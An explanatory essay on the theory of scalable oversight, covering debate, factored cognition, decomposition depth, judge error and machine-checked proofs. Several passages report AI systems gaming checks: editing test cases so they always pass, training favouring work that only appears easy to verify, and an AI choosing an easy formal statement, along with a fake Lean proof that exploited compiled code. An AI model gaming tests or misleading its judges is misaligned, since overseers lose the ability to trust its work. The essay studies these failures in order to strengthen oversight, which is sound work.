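# Structural parameters of AI oversight tasks and which could plausibly stay small

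## What it means for checking to be easy when a parameter is small

Oversight of an AI system means deciding whether its output is correct or acceptable, with far less effort than it took to produce. The judge is the person who decides, or a weaker AI model that people trust to stand in for one. A judge can read a short answer, but AI systems now write proofs, programs and research papers far longer than anyone will read. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that would still let a judge reward or reject such work correctly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the theory of these methods among its research priorities, and its agenda for that work, *Computational Complexity Theory*, argues that high assurance will take formal guarantees as well as experiments. The available guarantees tend to depend on some feature of the work being small, such as the number of levels in an argument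 or the number of claims in dispute. A parameter is a number like these, which describes the structure of a task separately from its size.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that is hard to check, in which an AI agent receives a question in quantitative social science, perhaps with some data sources, and returns a finished paper and its code. The instructions leave many choices open, and nobody has written down all the requirements. One unwritten requirement is that the agent must not compute hundreds of statistics for different subpopulations and then build its analysis around the most surprising one. A paper that breaks this rule can look sound on every page, because the fault lies in what the agent tried and left out. Even an expert would struggle to judge the paper and code as a whole directly. Mistaken verdicts during training also do damage.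 In slightly misconfigured software environments, AI systems have learned to edit the test cases so that they always pass, and in some cases the dishonesty spread to tasks unrelated to coding.

Proposals known as factored cognition break a large question into many small ones, give each to a separate worker (a person or a model) who sees little else, and combine the answers until they settle the original question. For the social-science paper, one worker might check that the regression code matches the formula in the text, and another that a cited article reports what the paper attributes to it. No worker has to understand the whole paper, but the total amount of work does not necessarily shrink, because workers still have to answer every small question.

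*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes a different method, in which two AI systems see the same question, state their answers and take turns making short statements. A human judge then picks the system that said the most useful true thing, and one side's win is the other's loss. The material may be too big to show the judge in full (examples include a ten-gigapixel picture of the sky and a hundred-page report), so the debaters reveal small parts of it as needed. The method relies on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, and Irving and colleagues treat whether this holds in any particular setting as an empirical question.

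Their example of counting primes shows how this works. Alice claims to know how many primes there are up to some enormous number x, and she also gives the count up to x/2. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one of the two halves is wrong, and Bob names a half that is wrong. Alice splits that half again, Bob picks again, and they continue until the range contains a single number, which the judge tests for primality. Apart from that one test, the judge only adds and subtracts. For a range of 2^n numbers, the debate takes about n rounds.

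### Fixed-parameter tractability

Computer scientists define exactly what it means for a problem to be easy when a parameter is small. Let n be the size of the input and k the parameter. The problem is fixed-parameter tractable if some algorithm solves it in time f(k)·n^c, where c is a constant and f is a computable function of k alone. The function f may grow very fast, but k cannot appear in the exponent of n.

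Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, illustrates the difference with two problems about graphs, which are networks of points and connecting edges. Vertex Cover asks whether some set of k points touches every edge. An algorithm can pick any untouched edge, try adding each of its two endpoints, since at least one must be in the set, and repeat. After k such choices there are at most 2^k branches, so the running time is 2^k times a fixed power of n. Clique asks whether the graph contains k points that are all connected to one another. The obvious method is to try every set of k points, which takes about n^k steps. Nobody knows how to remove k from the exponent of n, and the field's standard assumption, written FPT ≠ W[1], is that it can't be done. This assumption has not been refuted so far, but the stronger Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted in October 2026.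 Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, estimate that hundreds if not thousands of lower bounds relied on that hypothesis.

For an input of size one million, the two kinds of running time compare as follows.

| k | 2^k·n steps | Time at a billion steps a second | n^k steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | about 10^9 | 1 second | 10^60 |
| 20 | about 10^12 | 17 minutes | 10^120 |
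| 40 | about 10^18 | 35 years | 10^240 |

No computer will ever finish any of the computations in the last column. The middle of the table is more instructive because it shows that a fixed-parameter tractable algorithm can also be slow, taking 35 years at k = 40.

Oversight needs a condition that the textbook definition does not include. A factor of n in the number of steps is manageable when a machine performs them, but not when they are human judgements. At one minute each, a million judgements take nearly 17,000 hours, or about eight working years. A useful guarantee therefore has to limit the AI systems' work and the judge's work separately. The AI systems can take n^c steps, but the number of human judgements has to depend on k and hardly at all on n.

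A parameter can also be "small" in more than one sense. It might stay constant as the work grows, so that a proof ten times as long still contains, say, five disputed claims. Then f(k) is a fixed factor, whatever f is. Or the parameter might grow like the logarithm of n. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20 and that of a billion about 30, so work a thousand times larger adds only about ten to the parameter. Whether this growth is harmless depends on f, so a guarantee that requires a logarithmic parameter means little unless f is known. If f(k) is 2^k and k is log₂ n, then f(k) equals n and the total remains a fixed power of n. If f(k) is 2^(k²), the same parameter gives n^(log₂ n), which for a million is about 10^120.

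### The decomposition tree and the judge as an oracle

Factored cognition and debate both use a decomposition tree. Its root is the claim that the whole output is correct. That claim breaks into subclaims, and those into further subclaims, until the judge can settle each one directly. The branching number, q, is the number of subclaims that one claim breaks into, and the decomposition depth, d, is the number of levels. (Li and colleagues call q the "width", which means something else in graph theory.) Such a tree has up to q^d leaves.

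Whenever a claim is split into subclaims, a rule that all parties accept beforehand determines how the answers to the subclaims settle the original claim. In a proof, the rule is that every subclaim must hold. Looser rules suit less exact subjects. In the social-science case, Li and colleagues suppose that a modelling assumption counts as justified if most of the correct published papers in the area support it.

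The model treats the judge as a human-judgement oracle, a black box that takes one small question and returns yes or no. A protocol can question the oracle but cannot look inside it, since nobody can read the code by which a person judges. Checking one leaf takes one question, and checking every leaf takes q^d questions. The model makes theorems possible by measuring the judge's effort as a number of questions. However, it also defines the truth of a leaf as whatever the oracle answers, so the judge in the model cannot be wrong about a leaf.

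A protocol can require little work from the judge and still require a lot of computation overall. Li and colleagues point out that an earlier protocol, doubly-efficient debate, can reduce the number of questions to the judge to one, but its running time is still on the order of q^d, which they call infeasible in most cases.

A guarantee for such a protocol consists of completeness, meaning that correct answers can win, and soundness, meaning that wrong answers lose whatever strategy their defender adopts. The assumption that a parameter is small may not matter equally for both. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, the number of repetitions needed to reliably catch a wrong answer grows like ρ^d, where ρ measures how easily a few wrong subclaims can overturn a conclusion. The designers fix a limit on ρ in advance. Soundness then holds for any decomposition Alice might offer, because she loses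 if she exceeds the limit. Completeness holds only if a decomposition within the limit exists and Alice can find it. If the parameter were not small in real work, the protocol would still reject false claims, but it would also reject true ones. The overseers would then have to raise the limit and run more repetitions, or do without the work.

### An argument of a million steps

A detailed proof or the record of a long computation might have about a million steps, each of which a judge could check on its own. Such an argument can be arranged as a tree in many ways, and two of them differ enough to make a useful comparison.

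The halving tree follows a suggestion by Irving and colleagues for arguments that seem impossible to shorten, which is to state what the first half establishes and then choose which half to discuss in detail. Repeating this 20 times reaches a single step. The shallow tree instead divides the argument into 100 parts, each part into 100 sections, and each section into 100 steps.

| | Halving tree | Shallow tree |
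|---|---|---|
| Branching number q | 2 | 100 |
| Decomposition depth d | 20 | 3 |
| Leaves | 1,048,576 | 1,000,000 |
| Points at which answers combine | 1,048,575 | 10,101 |
| Subclaims on view along one path to a leaf | 40 | 300 |

A debate that follows one path down the halving tree shows the judge 40 subclaims and then one step to check. On the shallow tree the path is much shorter, but the judge sees 300 subclaims. If each claim splits into q subclaims and the tree has N leaves, a path shows about q·log N / log q subclaims. For a million leaves, this is lowest near q = 3, at about 38, and reaches 60 at q = 10. Depth alone therefore does not determine how much a judge has to read, but it can greatly affect other kinds of work. If a procedure's work grows like 2^d, where d is the depth, that factor is about a million on the halving tree and 8 on the shallow one, for the same argument.

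Halving also requires a short statement of what holds at the midpoint, and the number of leaves doesn't show whether one exists. When Alice counts primes, that statement is one number. After 500,000 steps of a computation, it is everything in memory that the remaining steps will use, so Irving and colleagues require the state of a simulation to stay moderate in size.

### The precedent in cognitive science

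Psychologists had a version of this discussion two decades earlier. Many theories describe human reasoning, vision or choice as the computation of a function that is NP-hard, which means (on the usual assumptions) that no algorithm computes it in a reasonable time for every input. Yet people reason, see and choose within seconds. One response was to accept only theories whose functions a computer could always evaluate in time polynomial in the size of the input. Van Rooij (2003), in *Tractable Cognition*, thought this too strict and proposed the FPT-Cognition thesis, which holds that human cognitive functions are fixed-parameter tractable for parameters that are small in practice. *The Tractable Cognition Thesis* (2008) further developed her idea that tractability constrains human cognition. *A Note On Tractability and AI* (2013) applied the thesis to artificial intelligence and noted that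 even when f is as steep as 2^O(k), an algorithm is still effective on inputs where k is guaranteed to be small.

The word "guaranteed" is crucial here, and van Rooij recognized the problem herself. Every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions are quick to verify, is fixed-parameter tractable for at least one parameter, because the parameter can be the size of the entire input. Showing that a problem is tractable "for some parameter" is therefore almost trivial. Mathematics can bound f, but in her account the range of k has to come from observation and psychological theory.

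Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of 'as if'-explanations*, turned this requirement into a procedure. A theorist checks whether the proposed function is intractable, sets plausible bounds on its parameters under normal conditions, and then analyses whether the restricted function is tractable. If no bounds work, the theory has to change. They compare tractability within such bounds to the flight of birds, which succeeds in ordinary air but fails in a violent enough storm. Whether a parameter stays small therefore depends on the conditions as well as the system, and anyone who assumes it does needs theoretical or empirical reasons.

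Intuition about which parameter matters is also unreliable. Reasoning about other people's beliefs can nest ("you believe that I believe that you believe"). Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik proved that the depth of nesting, or "order parameter", is not a source of intractability in their formal model of such reasoning, even though it seems the obvious one.

The analogy with cognition fails in one way that makes oversight harder. An AI system trained to win a judge's approval adapts what it submits, whereas the weather does not adapt to bring down birds. If work with a small parameter is approved more easily, training will favour work that only appears to have a small parameter.

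### Three tests for a parameter

A parameter has to pass three tests before a guarantee of oversight can safely rest on it.

1. Does it bound the cost of checking? There has to be a procedure whose demands on the judge stay low whenever the parameter is small, with an f mild enough for the values that occur. A parameter can look like the source of the difficulty and fail this test, as the nesting of beliefs did.

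2. Is it small in real outputs? The evidence has to come from the proofs, software and research that AI systems in fact produce. Theorems often assume the answer. AISI, for instance, lists as an open problem how to find out, for a given topic, whether evidence has the kind of independence that one debate protocol needs.

3. Can the judge measure it, so that a dishonest AI cannot fake it? The protocol of Li and colleagues shows what passing can look like. Each time Alice breaks up a claim, Bob computes the sensitivity of that step from the agreed rule and the answers she has given, and if it exceeds the limit she loses at once. Bob does not have to know which of her answers is false.

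Decomposition depth easily passes the third test, since anyone can count levels. But a low count proves little by itself, because whoever writes the million-step argument can reduce its depth from 20 to 3 just by splitting each claim into a hundred pieces.

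## Decomposition depth in factored cognition

Factored cognition grew out of a thought experiment about how much one person could work out with unlimited help from copies of themselves. In Paul Christiano's *Humans consulting HCH* (2016), a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question as he would if he could consult the machine. Asking it a question is like asking a copy of Hugh, who can ask another copy, and so on. Christiano named this process HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH".

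Beth Barnes, who ran debate experiments at OpenAI, illustrated HCH with an example on Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP. You want to know where to go on holiday, so one copy of you looks up flight prices, another looks up climates and a third looks up travel restrictions, and you combine what they report. Any of them can hand part of the job to further copies. Depth in HCH is the number of layers of helpers below the first person. The definition sets no limit on depth, so any real version has to add one. A version with real people also gets expensive quickly. Barnes pointed out that a tree of 30 nodes takes 30 people, since nobody may carry over what they saw at another node.

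Iterated amplification, also Christiano's idea, replaces the copies with a model and builds the tree from the bottom up:

1. A person answers small questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers.
2. The person takes on harder questions, splits them, passes the parts to the model and combines what comes back. This step is the amplification.
3. A new model learns to imitate the answers that the person and the first model produced together. This step is the distillation, and the new model now stands in for a person with one layer of helpers.
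4. The person works with the new model, and every further round adds a layer.

Depth here is the number of training rounds, and in debate it is the number of rounds of argument.

| Method | What depth counts | Who has to find the splits | Effort on a halving tree with a million leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| HCH with real people | Layers of helpers | The person at each node | About 2.1 million people |
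| Iterated amplification | Rounds of training | The person, in every round | About 20 rounds |
| Debate | Rounds of argument | The debaters | 20 rounds, then one leaf to judge |

### How depth grows with length

Much of the optimism about methods like iterated amplification comes from how slowly depth grows with the length of a task. If every split divides the work in half, a task of T steps needs log₂ T levels, so going from a thousand steps to a million adds only about ten levels. A binary tree of depth 99 has about 10^30 nodes, far too many for people to work through, but iterated amplification would need only about a hundred rounds of training to imitate it, if each round lost nothing.

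The two parts of a split can be unequal. If the larger part always keeps 90% of the steps, a million steps need 132 levels, and if it keeps 99%, they need 1,375. But if each split takes off a single step, the depth is 999,999 and the tree is effectively a list. For depth to stay logarithmic, each split has to remove a fixed share of the remaining steps, at a point that a short statement can describe, and some tasks have no such point.

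### The factored cognition hypothesis

The factored cognition hypothesis is that all difficult thinking can be split up in this way. Its most careful statement comes from the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, who distinguished two versions in the comments on *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, an essay by fellow alignment researcher Abram Demski.

In the strong version, a person can either answer any given question correctly or split it into subquestions and combine the subanswers into the correct answer. In the weak version, every question with a correct answer has some decomposition tree that a person can verify. This means the person can confirm each leaf, can confirm each higher answer assuming its subanswers are correct, and never accepts a wrong answer when the subanswers are correct.

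HCH and iterated amplification need the strong version, because a person has to think of the splits. Debate needs only the weak one, together with debaters capable enough to find the tree. The two versions can differ greatly, as the proof that there are infinitely many primes shows. If you multiply together all the primes on a finite list and add one, no prime on the list divides the result, so its prime factors are all missing from the list. Anyone with school mathematics can check this, but few who had never seen it would think of asking how to build a new prime from a list of old ones. Searching through every possible tree could close the gap, but only with an enormous amount of computation.

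Even the weak version contains several premises, and they are not equally plausible.

Factored cognition assumes that a decomposition exists. In Demski's counterexample, Plato ate fish for lunch two days before he met Socrates. "Fish" is then the correct answer to a question about that lunch, but no argument of any length could establish it. Shah replied that by "correct" he meant the answer people would want from an AI system if they knew everything the system knew, which in this case is that nobody can tell. This definition preserves the assumption by narrowing it. He also set aside questions whose answers an AI system knows but cannot justify to people, which may be among the most important questions for oversight.

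The premise about the human judge is also demanding. The judge must be able to settle every leaf, and one mistaken acceptance anywhere in the tree violates the premise.

Shah's definition sets no bound on depth. He argued that an honest first player always wins if the debate can go on as long as it needs to. She gives her subanswers, her opponent has to dispute one of them, and each dispute brings the debate one level closer to a leaf that the judge can confirm. A debate of fixed length might stop before reaching a leaf. For such debates, the hypothesis would have to be that every question has a verifiable tree of depth at most N, which Shah thought was presumably false.

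Complexity theory supports his view, at least in the formal setting. If the judge is an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and the number of rounds is polynomial in the length of the question, optimal debate can settle exactly the problems in PSPACE, those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. In 1972 Albert Meyer and Larry Stockmeyer proved that deciding whether two search patterns match the same strings takes exponential memory if the patterns may use a shorthand for repetition. Debates of polynomial depth therefore cannot settle every question of that kind.

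This result concerns the worst case, but most oversight concerns answers that an AI system has already reached. If the system reached an answer in T explicit steps, a tree over the record of those steps has about log T levels, provided that short statements can describe the points where the record is split. For such work, bounded depth may be the safest of the premises.

A limit on depth also needs a rule about who loses when the limit is reached. In the same thread, Demski imagined a player who insists that 2+2 is 5 because 2+3 is 6 and 5 is one less. Challenged on 2+3, the player can appeal to 2+4 in the same way, and so on without ever reaching a leaf. A limit stops this if the player making the claim loses when the rounds run out, but then a player defending a true answer also loses if its tree is deeper than the limit.

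Demski also questioned how much depth helps. In Irving and colleagues' analysis, additional rounds let the judge settle harder problems, but only because the judge accepts a debater's claims about enormous computations until the other side refutes them. Demski preferred a judge who weighs each claim on its merits. With such a judge, extra rounds help expose dishonest arguments, but the judge can settle only problems in NP, whose solutions are quick to verify.

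### Work that resists splitting

Some questions are hard to decompose because the answer depends on the whole context. In a long report, two statements hundreds of pages apart may contradict each other although each looks fine to the worker who checks it. A million claims form about 500 billion pairs, and any pair might conflict. A halving tree over all the pairs has 39 levels, compared with 20 for the claims themselves, so depth nearly doubles while the work grows half a million times. A debater who knows where the contradiction is can show the judge both statements, so the judge doesn't have to search for them. HCH has no such debater, so someone in the tree has to think of making the comparison. When a fault involves many claims at once, even a debater who can point them all out may not help, because the judge has to consider them all together.

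The social-science paper whose author fished for surprising subgroups is an example of this. Any worker can use the agent's logs to find out how many statistics it computed, but thinking to ask that question takes insight.

Expertise gained from examples is harder still. Barnes described knowledge that amounts to a heuristic having worked on all the training data. She said it is unclear how to check a debater's appeal to such a heuristic without going back through the data, which nobody can do each time. The objection is weaker for a heuristic that someone can put into words. A claim that a rule gave the right answer in 900,000 of a million labelled cases is a count. Debaters can repeatedly halve the set of cases, as they halve a range of primes, so 20 rounds would leave the judge a single case to check.

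An experienced radiologist may be unable to say what makes a shadow look wrong, and a neural network stores what it has learned as numbers. One could try to decompose the training itself. For a training run of 10^26 arithmetic operations, a halving tree has only 87 levels, but the first split would need a statement of what the network had learned by the midpoint. The only complete statement is the full list of its weights, which can run to hundreds of billions of numbers, far more than the judge can read.

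### Errors from level to level

Real judges also make mistakes. Suppose that each judgement in the tree is wrong with probability e, independently of the others, and let p be the chance that a claim at some level ends up with the wrong verdict. The chance one level higher depends on how the subclaims combine:

- If one wrong subclaim is enough to spoil the claim above it, the chance is about e + q·p, so each level multiplies the error by the branching number q. On the halving tree with e = 0.1%, it reaches 87% after ten levels.
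- If only one of the subclaims really matters, the chance is about e + p. The errors add up instead of multiplying, and after 20 levels they come to about 2%.
- If a claim rests on three subclaims and any two of them suffice, the chance is about e + 3p². For small e this settles just above e and stays there however deep the tree is.

Errors therefore depend most on the multiplier per level, which plays much the same role as ρ in Li and colleagues' protocol.

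Voting can help in the first of these cases. If several judges vote on each node, the chance of a wrong majority falls roughly exponentially with the number of judges. The number of judges per node then has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of nodes, and so in proportion to the depth. The figures below are for the halving tree with a million leaves and e = 0.1%.

| Procedure | Judgements | Chance that every verdict is right |
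|---|---|---|
| One judge at every node | 2.1 million | about 10^-911 |
| Three judges at every node | 6.3 million | 0.2% |
| Five judges at every node | 10.5 million | 98% |
| One judge, on a single path | 21 | 98% |

A debate with 21 judgements is as reliable as evaluating the whole tree, which takes more than ten million, but only if the opponent chooses the path that leads to the flaw.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested voting on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to a small language model, GPT-4.1 mini, chose one move, given only a written strategy, the current position and the previous move. The model chose wrongly about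 0.2% of the time, so without voting it would typically have made a mistake within the first thousand moves. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, since these tended to go with muddled reasoning. The system completed the puzzle without a mistake.

The vote follows the same mathematics as a gambler playing until one side is k points ahead. If a sample is right with probability p and the wrong samples all agree with one another, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k). For p = 0.998 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in 124 million times, so the whole run has a 99% chance of success. The required lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

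This result is impressive evidence about voting but much weaker evidence for the factored cognition hypothesis. The researchers supplied the strategy, so no model had to find a decomposition. The state between two moves is just the positions of 20 disks, and the moves form one long chain with no hierarchy of claims.

Voting also relies on judges making independent errors, which copies of one model often don't. If 1% of the errors in the table were common to all the judges, about 21 nodes would still get a wrong verdict, however many judges voted. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reports results for an agent built on GPT-5 on software tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the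 rest. Voting over more attempts would not have helped with the tasks it always failed.

### Experiments with decomposition

People have tried decomposition on less tidy material than Hanoi, though seldom with deep trees. Ought, a research non-profit, tested it with human workers in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Its researchers wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant judged whether a single step was valid, without seeing the review or the other steps. The method caught some of the false claims because their arguments contained implausible steps. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which undermined the method before depth could become a problem. Ought considered it brittle even for arguments of one to five steps.

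*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang et al., OpenAI, 2021) used a decomposition that needs no insight. A version of GPT-3 summarised each passage of a book, then summarised groups of those summaries, and continued until one remained. People could rate a summary at any level by comparing it with the text it summarised, without reading the book. The final test used 40 books published in 2020, averaging over 100,000 words, and people who had read them rated the summaries on a seven-point scale. About 5% of the best model's summaries scored 6, roughly the average for summaries written by people, and about 15% scored 5. The model's summaries included important events but often left out significant details or missed the broader context. One would expect this when whoever summarises a passage cannot know what will matter 300 pages later. GPT-3 was weak by current standards,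 so the scores are of historical interest, but a stronger model working passage by passage would lack the same information.

Newer systems let the model choose the splits. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Zhang, Kraska and Khattab put a long input into a programming environment instead of the model's prompt. The model writes code that searches the input, cuts out pieces and calls a language model on each. On a test that requires comparing pairs of entries across a long text, GPT-5 scored below 0.1% alone and 58% with this method. The result suggests that a capable model can find useful decompositions even when the answer depends on comparisons across the entire text. However, the called models could not make further calls, so the decomposition was only one level deep.

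In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) studied a different kind of depth, in which a weak trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then helps oversee one stronger still. They had language models of different strengths play four games in which an opponent tries to get something past an overseer, and rated the players on the Elo scale used in chess. From these ratings they estimated how often a whole chain of overseers would succeed when the top system was 400 points stronger than the first overseer. In chess, a player with a 400-point advantage scores about 91%.

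| Game | Estimated success of nested oversight |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia (a game of hidden roles) | 13.5% |
| Finding backdoors in code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

More levels make each gap smaller, but they also add places where the chain can fail. If each level succeeds 95% of the time, all ten levels in a chain succeed only about 60% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of levels for a given gap and found that success falls further as the system at the top gets stronger. Their results come from models of games, so the percentages may not carry over to real oversight, but they suggest that adding levels does not make up for unreliable ones.

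### How fast the work is growing

METR's time horizons give a rough idea of how quickly T is increasing. METR measures a task's length by how long a human expert takes to complete it, and a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported that the longest horizon in early 2026 was about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. METR published its newest results on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al.). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

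Each doubling of T adds one level to a halving tree, so this trend adds a little over three levels a year. If a judgeable step is one minute of expert work, a 40-hour week contains 2,400 steps and needs 12 levels. At the current pace, AI systems would reach tasks of a million such steps in about two and a half years, and the tree would gain fewer than nine levels.

The horizons are uncertain. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, partly because long tasks are scarce and hard to time. When METR (2026) enlarged its test suite to 228 tasks in January, 31 of them took eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. The gap between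 tests and real work may be larger than this error. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared 80%-success horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside two AI companies. The extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

These disagreements hardly affect depth, because depth grows with the logarithm of task length. A factor of 2.3 is about one level, the whole interval for Opus 4.6 spans fewer than four, and even a factor of 41 is between five and six. But the logarithm also makes depth a poor measure of difficulty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 adds as many levels as going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the first jump much easier for AI systems than the second.

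METR's choice of tasks matters more for factored cognition than its error bars do. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could divide them up. Its long tasks are ones that nobody can trivially split into independent pieces, such as debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. The work that is growing so quickly is therefore work with no obvious way to divide it. Checking that work may still be easier to divide than doing it, since a judge can often test the final fix and ignore the failed attempts. A judge cannot take that shortcut with the social-science paper, because the analyses that the agent tried and left out are the evidence against the paper.

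## Proof depth and what machine-checked proofs leave to people

Long tasks are hard to split when each step builds on what earlier steps found. Proof depth measures this dependence in an argument as the length of the longest chain of inferences in which each uses the one before. It differs from the argument's length, which is the total number of steps, and from decomposition depth, which is the depth of the tree that somebody builds over the steps to check them.

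| Argument of about a million steps | Proof depth | Levels in a halving tree |
|---|---|---|
| A million unrelated sums | 1 | 20 |
| Adding a million numbers in pairs, then the totals in pairs, down to one total | 20 | 20 |
| Doubling a number a million times | 1,000,000 | 20 |

Halving takes 20 levels even in the last row, where every step depends on all the earlier ones. A chain of eight doublings shows how this is possible. Alice says that doubling 3 eight times gives 768, through 6, 12, 24, 48, 96, 192 and 384. She writes down the midpoint, 48, and claims that four doublings take 3 to 48 and that four more take 48 to 768. A judge can check the second claim without knowing where the 48 came from. Splitting again at 12 and 192, and then once more, leaves eight claims such as "twice 96 is 192". The chain has proof depth 8, but the tree has only three levels. If Alice had said 778, Bob could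 trace the mistake to a single wrong doubling, as he did with the primes.

In the chain of a million doublings, the midpoint is a number with about 150,000 digits, too long for a human judge to use. But if Alice claims to know only the last three digits of the final answer, three digits are enough at every midpoint, because the last three digits of a number determine the last three of its double. In a proof, the midpoint has to include every earlier result that later steps still use. A separate parameter, dependency width, measures the number of these results.

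### How a proof checker works

Halving lets a judge skip most of the steps, while a proof checker goes through all of them automatically. Many of the AI-made proofs of 2026 come with a version written for the proof checker Lean. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version of Lean at Microsoft in 2013 to prove that programs are correct, according to *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026), a post on the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity.

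A mathematician or an AI system writes a theorem and its proof in Lean's formal language. Lean reduces the proof to elementary inferences, and a small program called the kernel checks that they follow the rules and end in the stated theorem. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (noze, 2026) explains that people only have to trust the kernel, so it doesn't matter whether a mathematician, a student or a language model wrote the proof.

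Formal proofs are much longer than the proofs people write for each other. Mathematicians call the ratio the de Bruijn factor, and one reader of the Computational Complexity post put it at around 1,000 for three formal developments about Turing machines. The extra length takes machine time but hardly any human time.

Fermat's Last Theorem is an extreme case. It states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents formalized the known proof in eleven days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*. The formal proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 smaller lemmas and about 13 million lines of Lean. Anthropic notes that Andrew Wiles's original proof ran to 129 pages and took months to verify. It also relied on a large earlier literature, which the agents had to formalize too.

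The longest chain through these theorems and lemmas could have up to about 560,000 links, but nobody had to know its length to accept the proof. The agents wrote down each theorem's statement before proving it, so their platform, Prove2Me, could check each proof separately, assuming the statements it relied on. This is the same method as the midpoint 48, applied at 29,511 places.

Circularity is the one gap left by checking proofs separately. If theorem A relies on B and B relies on A, each proof can be valid although neither theorem has any support. The final recheck therefore recompiled everything from source and confirmed that the dependency graph contained no loops. This test is mechanical, and the computation it requires depends on the size of the graph, regardless of its depth.

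Mistakes along the way did no lasting harm either. On the last day, an agent reviewing other agents' statements passed a false lemma, and a second agent found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it. If nobody had noticed, the agents would have wasted effort trying to prove the lemma, but the kernel would have kept the error out of the final theorem. In the previous section's decomposition trees, by contrast, one judge's mistake could undermine every claim above it in the tree.

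Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. On a 96-core machine, it took nearly twenty times as long to compile as Mathlib, the Lean community's library of mathematics, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*.

### What people still have to check

Every formal proof starts from axioms, and Lean can list the ones a theorem depends on. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three axioms. A longer list needs an explanation, as a short fake proof of Fermat's theorem showed in September 2026.

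The fake proof used a command that lets Lean run compiled code instead of checking each step in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes how the company's researchers found a text-handling function whose compiled version disagreed with its logical definition. A certain piece of text was empty by the definition, but the compiled code returned a full sentence. Lean could therefore prove that an empty text equals a non-empty one, a contradiction from which it could prove anything. The kernel had no flaw, and the fake proof's list of axioms showed a fourth entry, which the command had added.

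The formal statement needs more care, because the kernel only checks that the proof fits the statement. Naskrecki (2026), in *VIASM Mini-Course · Hanoi 2026 · Lecture 6*, gives a toy example in which someone tries to formalize the claim that every prime greater than 2 is odd, but writes "equal to 4" instead of "greater than 2". No prime equals 4, so the statement is vacuously true and the kernel accepts a trivial proof.

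People also have to check the definitions that the statement uses, but not those that appear only in the proof. In a demonstration by de Moura, an AI system received the definition of a prime and the statement that there are infinitely many primes, and had to prove it without Mathlib. The system defined the factorial function on its own and proved lemmas about it. To understand the theorem, a reader needs the definition of a prime but can ignore the factorial function.

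The same rule lets people skip most of the reading for Fermat's theorem. Most of the 13 million lines concern elliptic curves, modular forms and other advanced objects, but the theorem's statement involves only whole numbers, addition and powers. If Claude had defined one of the advanced objects in a nonstandard way and the proof still passed the machine check, the theorem would still be true.

People wrote the one-line goal for that project, and a comparison program confirmed that it matches the statement in Mathlib. Buzzard also checked for cheating by having an agent flag every line that was neither a definition nor part of a proof. He read the roughly 100 lines it flagged and found that they defined shorthand for writing proofs.

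It helps if someone other than the prover writes the statement in advance, because an AI system that picks its own statement can pick an easy one. Members of the Lean community (2025) discussed a formal proof of several thousand lines, nearly all written by ChatGPT. Its human authors argued that readers needn't worry that it proved the wrong theorem, since the statement was already in Google DeepMind's collection of formal conjectures.

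### Whether the human part stays small

The published figures for AI-made proofs from 2026 allow a rough comparison between the size of a proof and the size of its statement. The figures are uneven, though, and for many of the proofs nobody has counted the longest chain.

| Result | Proof | What people have to check |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem | 13 million lines of Lean | One line about whole numbers |
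| OpenAI's ten results of August | 249 pages | Twelve formal statements |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis (OpenAI's refutation) | About 60 pages | One bound on running time, with definitions of formulas and machines |
| Invariant subspace problem | Five pages | One sentence about operators on a Hilbert space |

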